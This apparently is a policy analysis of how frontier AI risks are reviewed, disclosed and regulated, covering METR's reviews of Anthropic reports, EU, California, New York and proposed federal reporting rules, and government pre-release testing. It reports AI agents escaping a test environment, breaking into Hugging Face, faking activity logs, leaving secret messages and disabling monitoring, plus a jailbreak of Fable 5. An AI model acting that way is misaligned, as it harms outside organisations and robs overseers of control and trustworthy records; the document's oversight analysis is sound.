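METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but not with all of Anthropic's reasoning. It thought Opus 4 could in theory pursue bad aims "instinctively", without writing anything down, and that evaluation awareness might distort the tests more than Anthropic allowed for. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of the criticisms. A nondisclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication, and Anthropic made no changes.

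### What METR found in 2026

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there might be more. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers don't have that evidence before a model is released, or when a model is used only inside the company.

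METR was much more critical in May, when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. METR had non-public materials from Anthropic and could use some information from a previous review. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

It mainly criticised a survey in which Anthropic had asked staff about their use of the model. METR thought the survey had too few participants, overly coarse answer options and poor framing. In its own earlier research, METR had also found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. When summarising the results, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more when the sample is small. The company had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of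 the work.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

METR wrote a second review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make to the public report. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* again finds that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR advised readers to use the first review because it assessed the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. This advice is sensible, since a company that can correct its work before anyone sees the criticism will look more reliable than it was.

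The terms of these reviews vary a good deal. For the misalignment section of the August 2026 report, the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in overseeing the company, also had the power to request an outside review of the report but had not used it (Zvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

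Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November assessment of AI research at the company. METR provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

In November 2026 METR could tell readers only that they were missing a lot, whereas a year earlier it could assure them that they were missing little. In the disagreement that followed, Ajeya Cotra of METR said in a comment quoted by Zvi that she thought Anthropic had probably already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Days later, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered its threshold for automated research, and Zvi objected that METR's findings left no room for such confidence. Readers without the redacted evidence have little means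 of deciding who is right.

### What evaluators should disclose

The Canadian AI Safety Institute has published guidance for anyone who tests AI models, whether a developer, a government agency or an outsider. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much openness as possible. At a minimum, evaluators should disclose:

- why they ran the test, and which uses of the model it concerns
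- what they measured and how
- the exact version of the model and its settings
- the uncertainty and limitations of the results
- any conflict of interest, including their relationship with the developer

Some details are easy to overlook. For example, if evaluators use another AI model to mark the answers, they should name it, publish the instructions they gave it and say how far people checked its marks.

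The guidance also recommends confidence intervals for almost all results. If a model answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, roughly the range of scores to expect on other sets of similar questions. If a second model scores 87, its interval is about 79% to 92%, so its four-point lead could easily be chance. Comparing the two models question by question would be a more sensitive test, but a reader who has only the totals cannot do it.

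Evaluators should withhold some material, because developers may train later models on published questions, and the test will then no longer show how a model handles something new. The institute therefore suggests keeping a large share of the questions private, although researchers still disagree about how much. For dangerous subjects, it favours tiers much like the Frontier Model Forum's. Evaluators can still tell the public how they created and checked the questions, and perhaps offer invented examples.

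The guidance does not ask evaluators to say in advance which result would change their conclusion. Such a request would have answered Zvi's complaint about the biology threshold. METR had recommended something similar in 2025, when it asked Anthropic to spell out which evidence was critical to its argument.

### What published reports leave out

A company may omit a bad result on purpose, or because it does not know about it. On July 30, 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment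 of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). METR had warned in its 2025 review that a company's claim to have found no worrying incidents is only as convincing as its efforts to look for them.

Companies also use different tests, so readers often cannot compare their results. For example, Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development, but it measures this on its own scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. "Leading" is AL4, which means completing most of a task from a general instruction. The share was less than 1% as recently as February 2026. Anthropic would like other companies to publish similar figures but acknowledges that there is no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

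Even measurements from a single company can give very different impressions. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR it made them about 12 times as productive, while benchmark scores were rising at only 1.9 times the earlier rate. Both figures could be accurate, because people can do their own tasks much faster without speeding up the whole company as much. A report that included only one of them would mislead many readers.

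Models that companies use only internally are the hardest for the public to follow. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores flagship products, and companies normally publish a system card when they release a model. Anthropic's August risk report also covered Model 2, which the company had no plans to release, but it only described the situation up to July 15, too early to include Models 3 and 4. Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3. According to Zvi, METR had tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, so tests of the public model would understate what the company had already built.

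## What the law requires companies to report

Developers choose most of what goes into their system cards and risk reports, but the law now requires some of the content. Companies must also send governments material that the public does not see. Such rules are already in force in the European Union and California, New York's take effect on January 1, 2027, and a federal bill is before Congress.

### The European Union

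The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means they could cause large-scale harm. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the company learns that it will. The Commission publishes a list of these models.

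Under Article 53, the company must keep technical documentation on how it designed, trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The public gets only a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires the company to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

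The Code of Practice sets deadlines for these duties. It is voluntary, but following it makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta refused. A signatory must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts a model on the European market. The report describes the model, the risk assessment, the safeguards and any work by outside evaluators. It must also explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Zvi wanted a similar explanation of Anthropic's biology threshold, but under the Code the explanation goes to a regulator.

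The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the office agrees and the company sends an interim version first. The company must normally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. The public may get a summary, but only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

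The Code also sets deadlines for the first report of an incident. A company has two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation a company has to keep, plus any further information it needs to judge whether the company is complying. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and set a deadline. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for an incomplete or misleading answer to a request. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission also has a separate power to test the model itself.

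These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply. Officials must keep what they receive confidential, although they may share it with governments outside the EU that sign confidentiality agreements. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that American officials could therefore learn about American models from the EU.

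### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 1, 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

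SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model may already be too high. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, which suggests that the law does not treat them as frontier models. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained one larger model, but several of the law's duties apply to each model separately. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. California's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, on whether to update the definitions.

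A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, secures unreleased models, uses outside assessors and manages its internal use of AI. It must review the framework at least once a year and has 30 days to publish and justify any material change. The law lets the company choose the thresholds and tests, but the company must comply with its published framework.

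Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. A smaller developer's report contains little beyond the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet this requirement by publishing the information in a system card.

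Under a different rule for internal use, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its own models. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law sets no minimum content for these assessments, and Arnold and Llerena, lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, warn that such a gap gives a company a reason to do fewer or weaker assessments.

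Companies must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office need not publish any of these reports, and they are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the public will get an annual summary of incidents with the details combined and the names removed.

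California can pass incident reports to the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries on internal use. Those summaries are more likely to concern models that nobody outside the company has seen. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions hard to understand, since the federal government will often have to act on threats to national security.

Under SB 53, a company may redact what is necessary from the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. The law does not assign anyone to check whether a redaction was necessary.

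The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. A company can incur a penalty by failing to publish or report what the law requires, by breaking its own framework, or by making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The first public accusation came within weeks, in February 2026, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law over its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

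### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and amendments to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies most of SB 53, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, the framework, the transparency report and the rules on redaction. The amended act defines a critical safety incident in the same words as SB 53.

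The main change is a faster deadline for reporting incidents. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. Without the second condition, a company could postpone its deadline by taking a long time to reach a conclusion. Developers send reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office must agree to any alternative to the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries, and it may share the summaries with other parts of government.

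New York will also require large developers to file a statement of their identity and, if they are privately held, their ownership before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Each large developer pays a share of the cost of running the scheme.

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from New York's public records law too. The office's first annual report is not due until January 2028. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50. The attorney general enforces the Act. Private citizens cannot sue under it, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

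### The proposed FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The House referred the bill to two committees the same day. It has not become law, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the first committee, Energy and Commerce.

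The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the same basic documents as California but have more people check them. It would create a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to set minimum requirements for frameworks and receive reports. The bill defines a "large" developer as one that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Because the revenue threshold is so low, the bill would cover a well-funded laboratory that had sold very little. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

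Large developers would have to hire a third party every year to audit whether they follow their own framework. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the company, and its pay could not depend on the result. It would see unredacted material, though the company could restrict note-taking and require that documents be read on its premises. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

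A company can pass this kind of audit by fully following a weak framework. Very large developers would therefore also have to retain a government-licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. The bill defines them as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not correct its work before the government saw the criticism.

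The treatment of redactions also improves on the state laws. A company that redacts a publication would have to send the Under Secretary the full version. If federal or state attorneys general thought a verifier's report had been redacted too heavily, they could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions within 30 days. The drafting is untidy in places. One clause requires that the Under Secretary receive a redacted copy of the annual audit, while another appears to require the full one.

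Most violations would cost up to $1 million each, and every day would count separately, so a report 30 days late could cost $30 million. State attorneys general who opted in could receive reports and sue. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But the bill's reporting rules on false statements are narrower than SB 53's. They cover only knowingly false statements in the transparency report, and false statements in a large developer's registration statement or a very large developer's response to its verifier. SB 53 covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever the company makes them.

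### Did the OpenAI break-in have to be reported?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, state that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53. The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
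2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

As far as anyone has reported, the agents injured nobody, which rules out the first and third parts. The second isn't met because SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm to Hugging Face was far below those thresholds. Legislators had narrowed the definition with amendments that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly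 committee analysis.

Only the fourth part is left. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the break-in could well count as happening outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. The hardest element to satisfy was increased catastrophic risk, because an intrusion with limited financial damage is much less serious than mass injury. They concluded that it was "far from clear" whether the law applied, and that it arguably did not.

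SB 53's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. Goyal and colleagues put the exclusion too broadly when they describe the law as covering dangerous behaviour "outside of an evaluation". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also puts it too broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI was testing whether its models could carry out assigned hacking tasks, not whether they would deceive the company and attack an outsider.

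State officials reached the same conclusion as Goyal and colleagues. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Nobody quoted in these accounts argues that OpenAI clearly had to report it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says the incident would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

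Later evidence weakens the official answer. In late August, outside investigators reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks very much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The law also requires an incident to demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe, but the incident need not cause one. A regulator could reasonably argue that hundreds of agents attacking a company without human direction demonstrated that risk. But no court has ruled on the point, and the office that receives the reports has taken the opposite view.

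The result depends heavily on a few words, as a comparison of the four regimes shows.

| Rules | Closest category | Deadline | Would they cover the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Deceiving the developer, with increased catastrophic risk | 15 days | Officials say no; Arnold and Llerena call it unclear |
| RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours | The same doubt, and the Act was not yet in force |
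| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Possibly, but it is uncertain how this applies to models not yet on the EU market |
| FRONTIER Act | Loss of control of a frontier model | 72 hours | Very probably, if it became law |

The federal bill has a different result because it leaves out "causing death or bodily injury". It also omits that condition for stolen model weights. This is sensible, because a government that learns of a theft only after someone has used the model to hurt people can no longer prevent that harm. However, the bill does not define loss of control, so companies and officials could still disagree about whether smaller escapes count.

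California might have learned little even from a mandatory report, which only has to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would want to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether there had been earlier warnings. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review reports but gives it no power to demand such details.

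Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking or biology, or that expose a security failure. This would cover many near misses, as Kolt and colleagues wanted and the Frontier Model Forum did not. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena would give companies more time to report less urgent events and let them send a brief notice first and details later. Companies could also combine some reports and remove identifying details.

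Changing the law now has some support. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. At an October hearing on how SB 53 was working, lawmakers promised a "comprehensive" package of bills for the next session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the existing law.

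### Courts and securities filings

A prosecutor or a private claimant can sometimes obtain information that a reporting law does not cover. After the break-in, 15 states jointly demanded information from OpenAI in a letter, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Such a letter has little force by itself, and members of Congress had also demanded records with little success. In October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a formal legal demand for evidence.

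Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the suit centrally alleges OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The suit's two claims rest on older and broader laws than SB 53, one against unfair or fraudulent business practices and the other against public nuisances. The state wants court orders changing how OpenAI works, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

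*California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 cyberattacks, but the figure shows how much the public had not known. Nobody outside OpenAI and the government can tell whether the company reported any of these cases under SB 53, because such reports are confidential.

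The complaint also mentions OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Depending on the details, this could fit the fourth part of SB 53's definition better than the break-in does. Bonta argues that the full extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). OpenAI told CBS News that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, and that the suit appeared to single it out over something every major laboratory faces (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

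If the case goes ahead, the state can use discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery can reach internal messages and raw logs that no reporting law mentions. But it is slow and covers only material relevant to the claims. A judge may keep trade secrets sealed, and a settlement could end the case before most of the evidence became public.

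Securities law requires disclosure earlier, and its main documents are public. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement describing its business and the main risks to investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the statement misstates a material fact or omits one it needed to include. Reuters reported on September 29, 2026, that Anthropic had warned in its filing for a stock-market listing that AI may pose existential risks to humanity.

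A general warning of this kind contains little information about any particular model. Companies that sell shares to the public must keep filing reports after listing, while those that stay private mostly don't have to. In both cases the legal test is what a reasonable investor would consider important, so a company might not have to disclose a dangerous capability that was unlikely to affect its profits.

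## Government testing of models before release

Officials who read a company's report see only the tests that the company chose to run and describe. Some governments therefore test models themselves. In the United States and Britain, developers voluntarily share unreleased models with the government. The European Commission can legally demand access, but mostly to models already on the market.

### How American officials obtain a model

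CAISI tests models under agreements with individual developers. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with it since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

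Developers often give testers a version of the model with reduced safeguards or none, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. Testers can work in classified facilities, and specialists from other agencies join them through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI mainly tests for abilities that would help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and it can test the model again after release. But CAISI has no permanent basis in law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, so an administration can change its work without asking Congress.

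CAISI's published comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, gives some idea of how CAISI tests models. It combined nine public benchmarks, in subjects such as cybersecurity and mathematics, with an internal test called PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite software tools in a different programming language. The comparison ranked models by general ability, which cannot show whether a model would help someone attack a water company. The TRAINS Taskforce has not disclosed which benchmarks it will use, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*.

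President Trump created a second route when he signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes this procedure:

1. Security agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
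2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, so officials could have the model well before the public does. News reports usually describe the 30 days as a period before public release. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. Lawfare reports that the loudest objection to that draft was that it would slow American developers in the race with China.

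The order gives officials no power to stop a release, and it does not specify what should happen if a model does alarmingly well on the benchmark. So a developer could in principle take part, learn that officials consider its model dangerous, and release it anyway.

### The decision not to publish the framework

The order left the details to a "voluntary framework", which officials finished by the deadline at the start of August. On August 4 they went through it with invited companies and said the White House would not publish it. Most public information about the framework comes from people briefed on that meeting, who described its contents to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026).

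A covered model is reportedly a closed one (its developer does not publish the weights) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed access logs. Officials from several parts of the administration would share the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, which makes the test more relevant but leaves less time to fix problems.

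The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, a White House official replied that being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" something to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). This hardly explains why the framework was withheld. Officials did not respond when Semafor asked for a reason, and the framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

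When the rules of a voluntary scheme are secret, companies that have not seen them have less reason to join. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, but a smaller developer may not even know whether its model qualifies. Allied governments are also unsure whether any of them could be a "trusted partner", and neither the EU nor Britain would tell Axios what it knew (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

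The government has a good case for keeping its test questions secret, but withholding the rest of the framework is harder to justify. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and compares the framework with export rules for encryption. For decades the government published the key lengths that triggered those rules while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could do the same for AI by publishing the capabilities that trigger a review, the deadlines, and the possible outcomes.

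Excluding open models is also awkward, because nobody can recall weights once they are public, so a check before release matters more for these models than for closed ones. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, whose developers have no wish to please Washington. He is right about those models, but some American companies publish open models too.

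### The June withdrawals and the licensing argument

The government took its strongest action against a model outside the framework. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

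The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* traces the order to reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten it to perform forbidden hacking tasks. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. Commerce already had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release, but a discovery by another company reportedly triggered the order. The government published no evaluation that would let outsiders judge who was right.

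Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1, after nineteen days. As a condition of restoring it, the company had agreed to look actively for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 became available again only to approved American organisations.

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 during the shutdown. On June 26, at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI did not want this to become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad release on July 8.

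Adam Conner (2026) described the result as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October. He makes the argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that the government now sets a secret standard for models, helps to choose who gets them first and has told one company when it could release its product. OpenAI may have agreed freely to delay GPT-5.6, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner also worries that, under secret rules, an administration could favour its own party's campaign by giving it early access to a powerful model and refusing the other party.

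Conner writes for a think tank close to the Democrats, but some conservatives and libertarians agree with him. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had made much the same complaint in June.

The administration's answer on licensing is that the order itself states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. On the June action, an unnamed senior official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate, according to the Atlantic Council. An article in Just Security lends some support to the answer on licensing. It argues that the president could not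 lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute, and that courts would have stopped any attempt. The legal basis for the June action also looks weak. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, as an essay for the Harvard Law Review notes.

This is not legally a licensing system, because OpenAI would apparently have broken no law by releasing GPT-5.6 in June. But a company that refuses a request now risks losing its product at 90 minutes' notice. Conner's critique is right about the pressure, though what happened to two companies over a few weeks is weak evidence of a settled system. In one respect companies are worse off than under real licensing, which would normally give them written criteria and a right of appeal.

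The two sides disagree less about whether a government should ever block a model. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to block models, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

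### Britain and the European Union

UK AISI also depends on developers' consent, so it can warn a company about a model but cannot delay its release. Its American counterpart, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The two bodies sometimes work together. In July 2026 they published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop software exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. Khanna (2026), a letter from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna to the Commerce Secretary, cites this result.

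Britain's main difficulty is that the leading developers are American. Under the Seoul commitments, they decide whether to share unpublished information with Britain, and since June they have also had to consider what the US government allows. A ban on all foreign nationals would cover British testers unless it exempted them. Conner says it is an open question whether the unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

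The European Commission has the strongest powers on paper. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the company is complying with the Act, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after its panel of independent scientists has raised an alert. The Commission can appoint outside experts as evaluators. It can also demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a company that refuses.

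If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the company to reduce the risk. The Commission can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and both requests carry the threat of a fine. But the Act does not require a company to wait for approval before release, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. The Commission therefore has little power to delay a release.

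The European Commission has also relied on agreement for early access. On June 1, 2026, two months before its enforcement powers began, it confirmed a deal with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Eleven days later, the US government barred foreigners from Mythos 5. If it imposed another such ban, a company could face both a European demand for access and an American order forbidding it.

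| Arrangement | How officials get the model | Can they delay its release? | Who sees the findings | What the public has seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US framework | The developer offers it, up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | Not under the order, though officials have used requests and export controls | Officials, plus developers and researchers "as appropriate" | The order, but neither the framework nor the benchmark |
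| CAISI agreements | The developer agrees to supply it | No | CAISI, other agencies and the developer | Evaluations of Chinese models, but few reports since June 2026 |
| UK AISI | The developer agrees to supply it | No | British officials and the developer | Research, guidance and some evaluations, such as that of Kimi K3 |
| EU AI Office | By legal demand, or by agreement before release | Rarely, but the Commission can seek withdrawal afterwards | The Commission and any experts it appoints | The Act does not require it to publish results |

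### Whether governments make good testers

The best reason to involve a government is that its officials know things a company cannot. An intelligence agency may know which networks foreign hackers are trying to enter and what is still stopping them, so it can judge whether a model would remove that obstacle. Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) praises the NSA's expertise in a letter that also asks the White House to let CAISI continue its own work. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the order, expects early access to improve the government's knowledge of AI and help it protect infrastructure.

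Governments can also back a finding with legal force, which nonprofits cannot do. The Commerce Department did so in June, though clumsily. Government testers do not profit when a model sells, but they can have other conflicts of interest. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons, and the two were still in court when CAISI renewed its agreement to test Anthropic's models.

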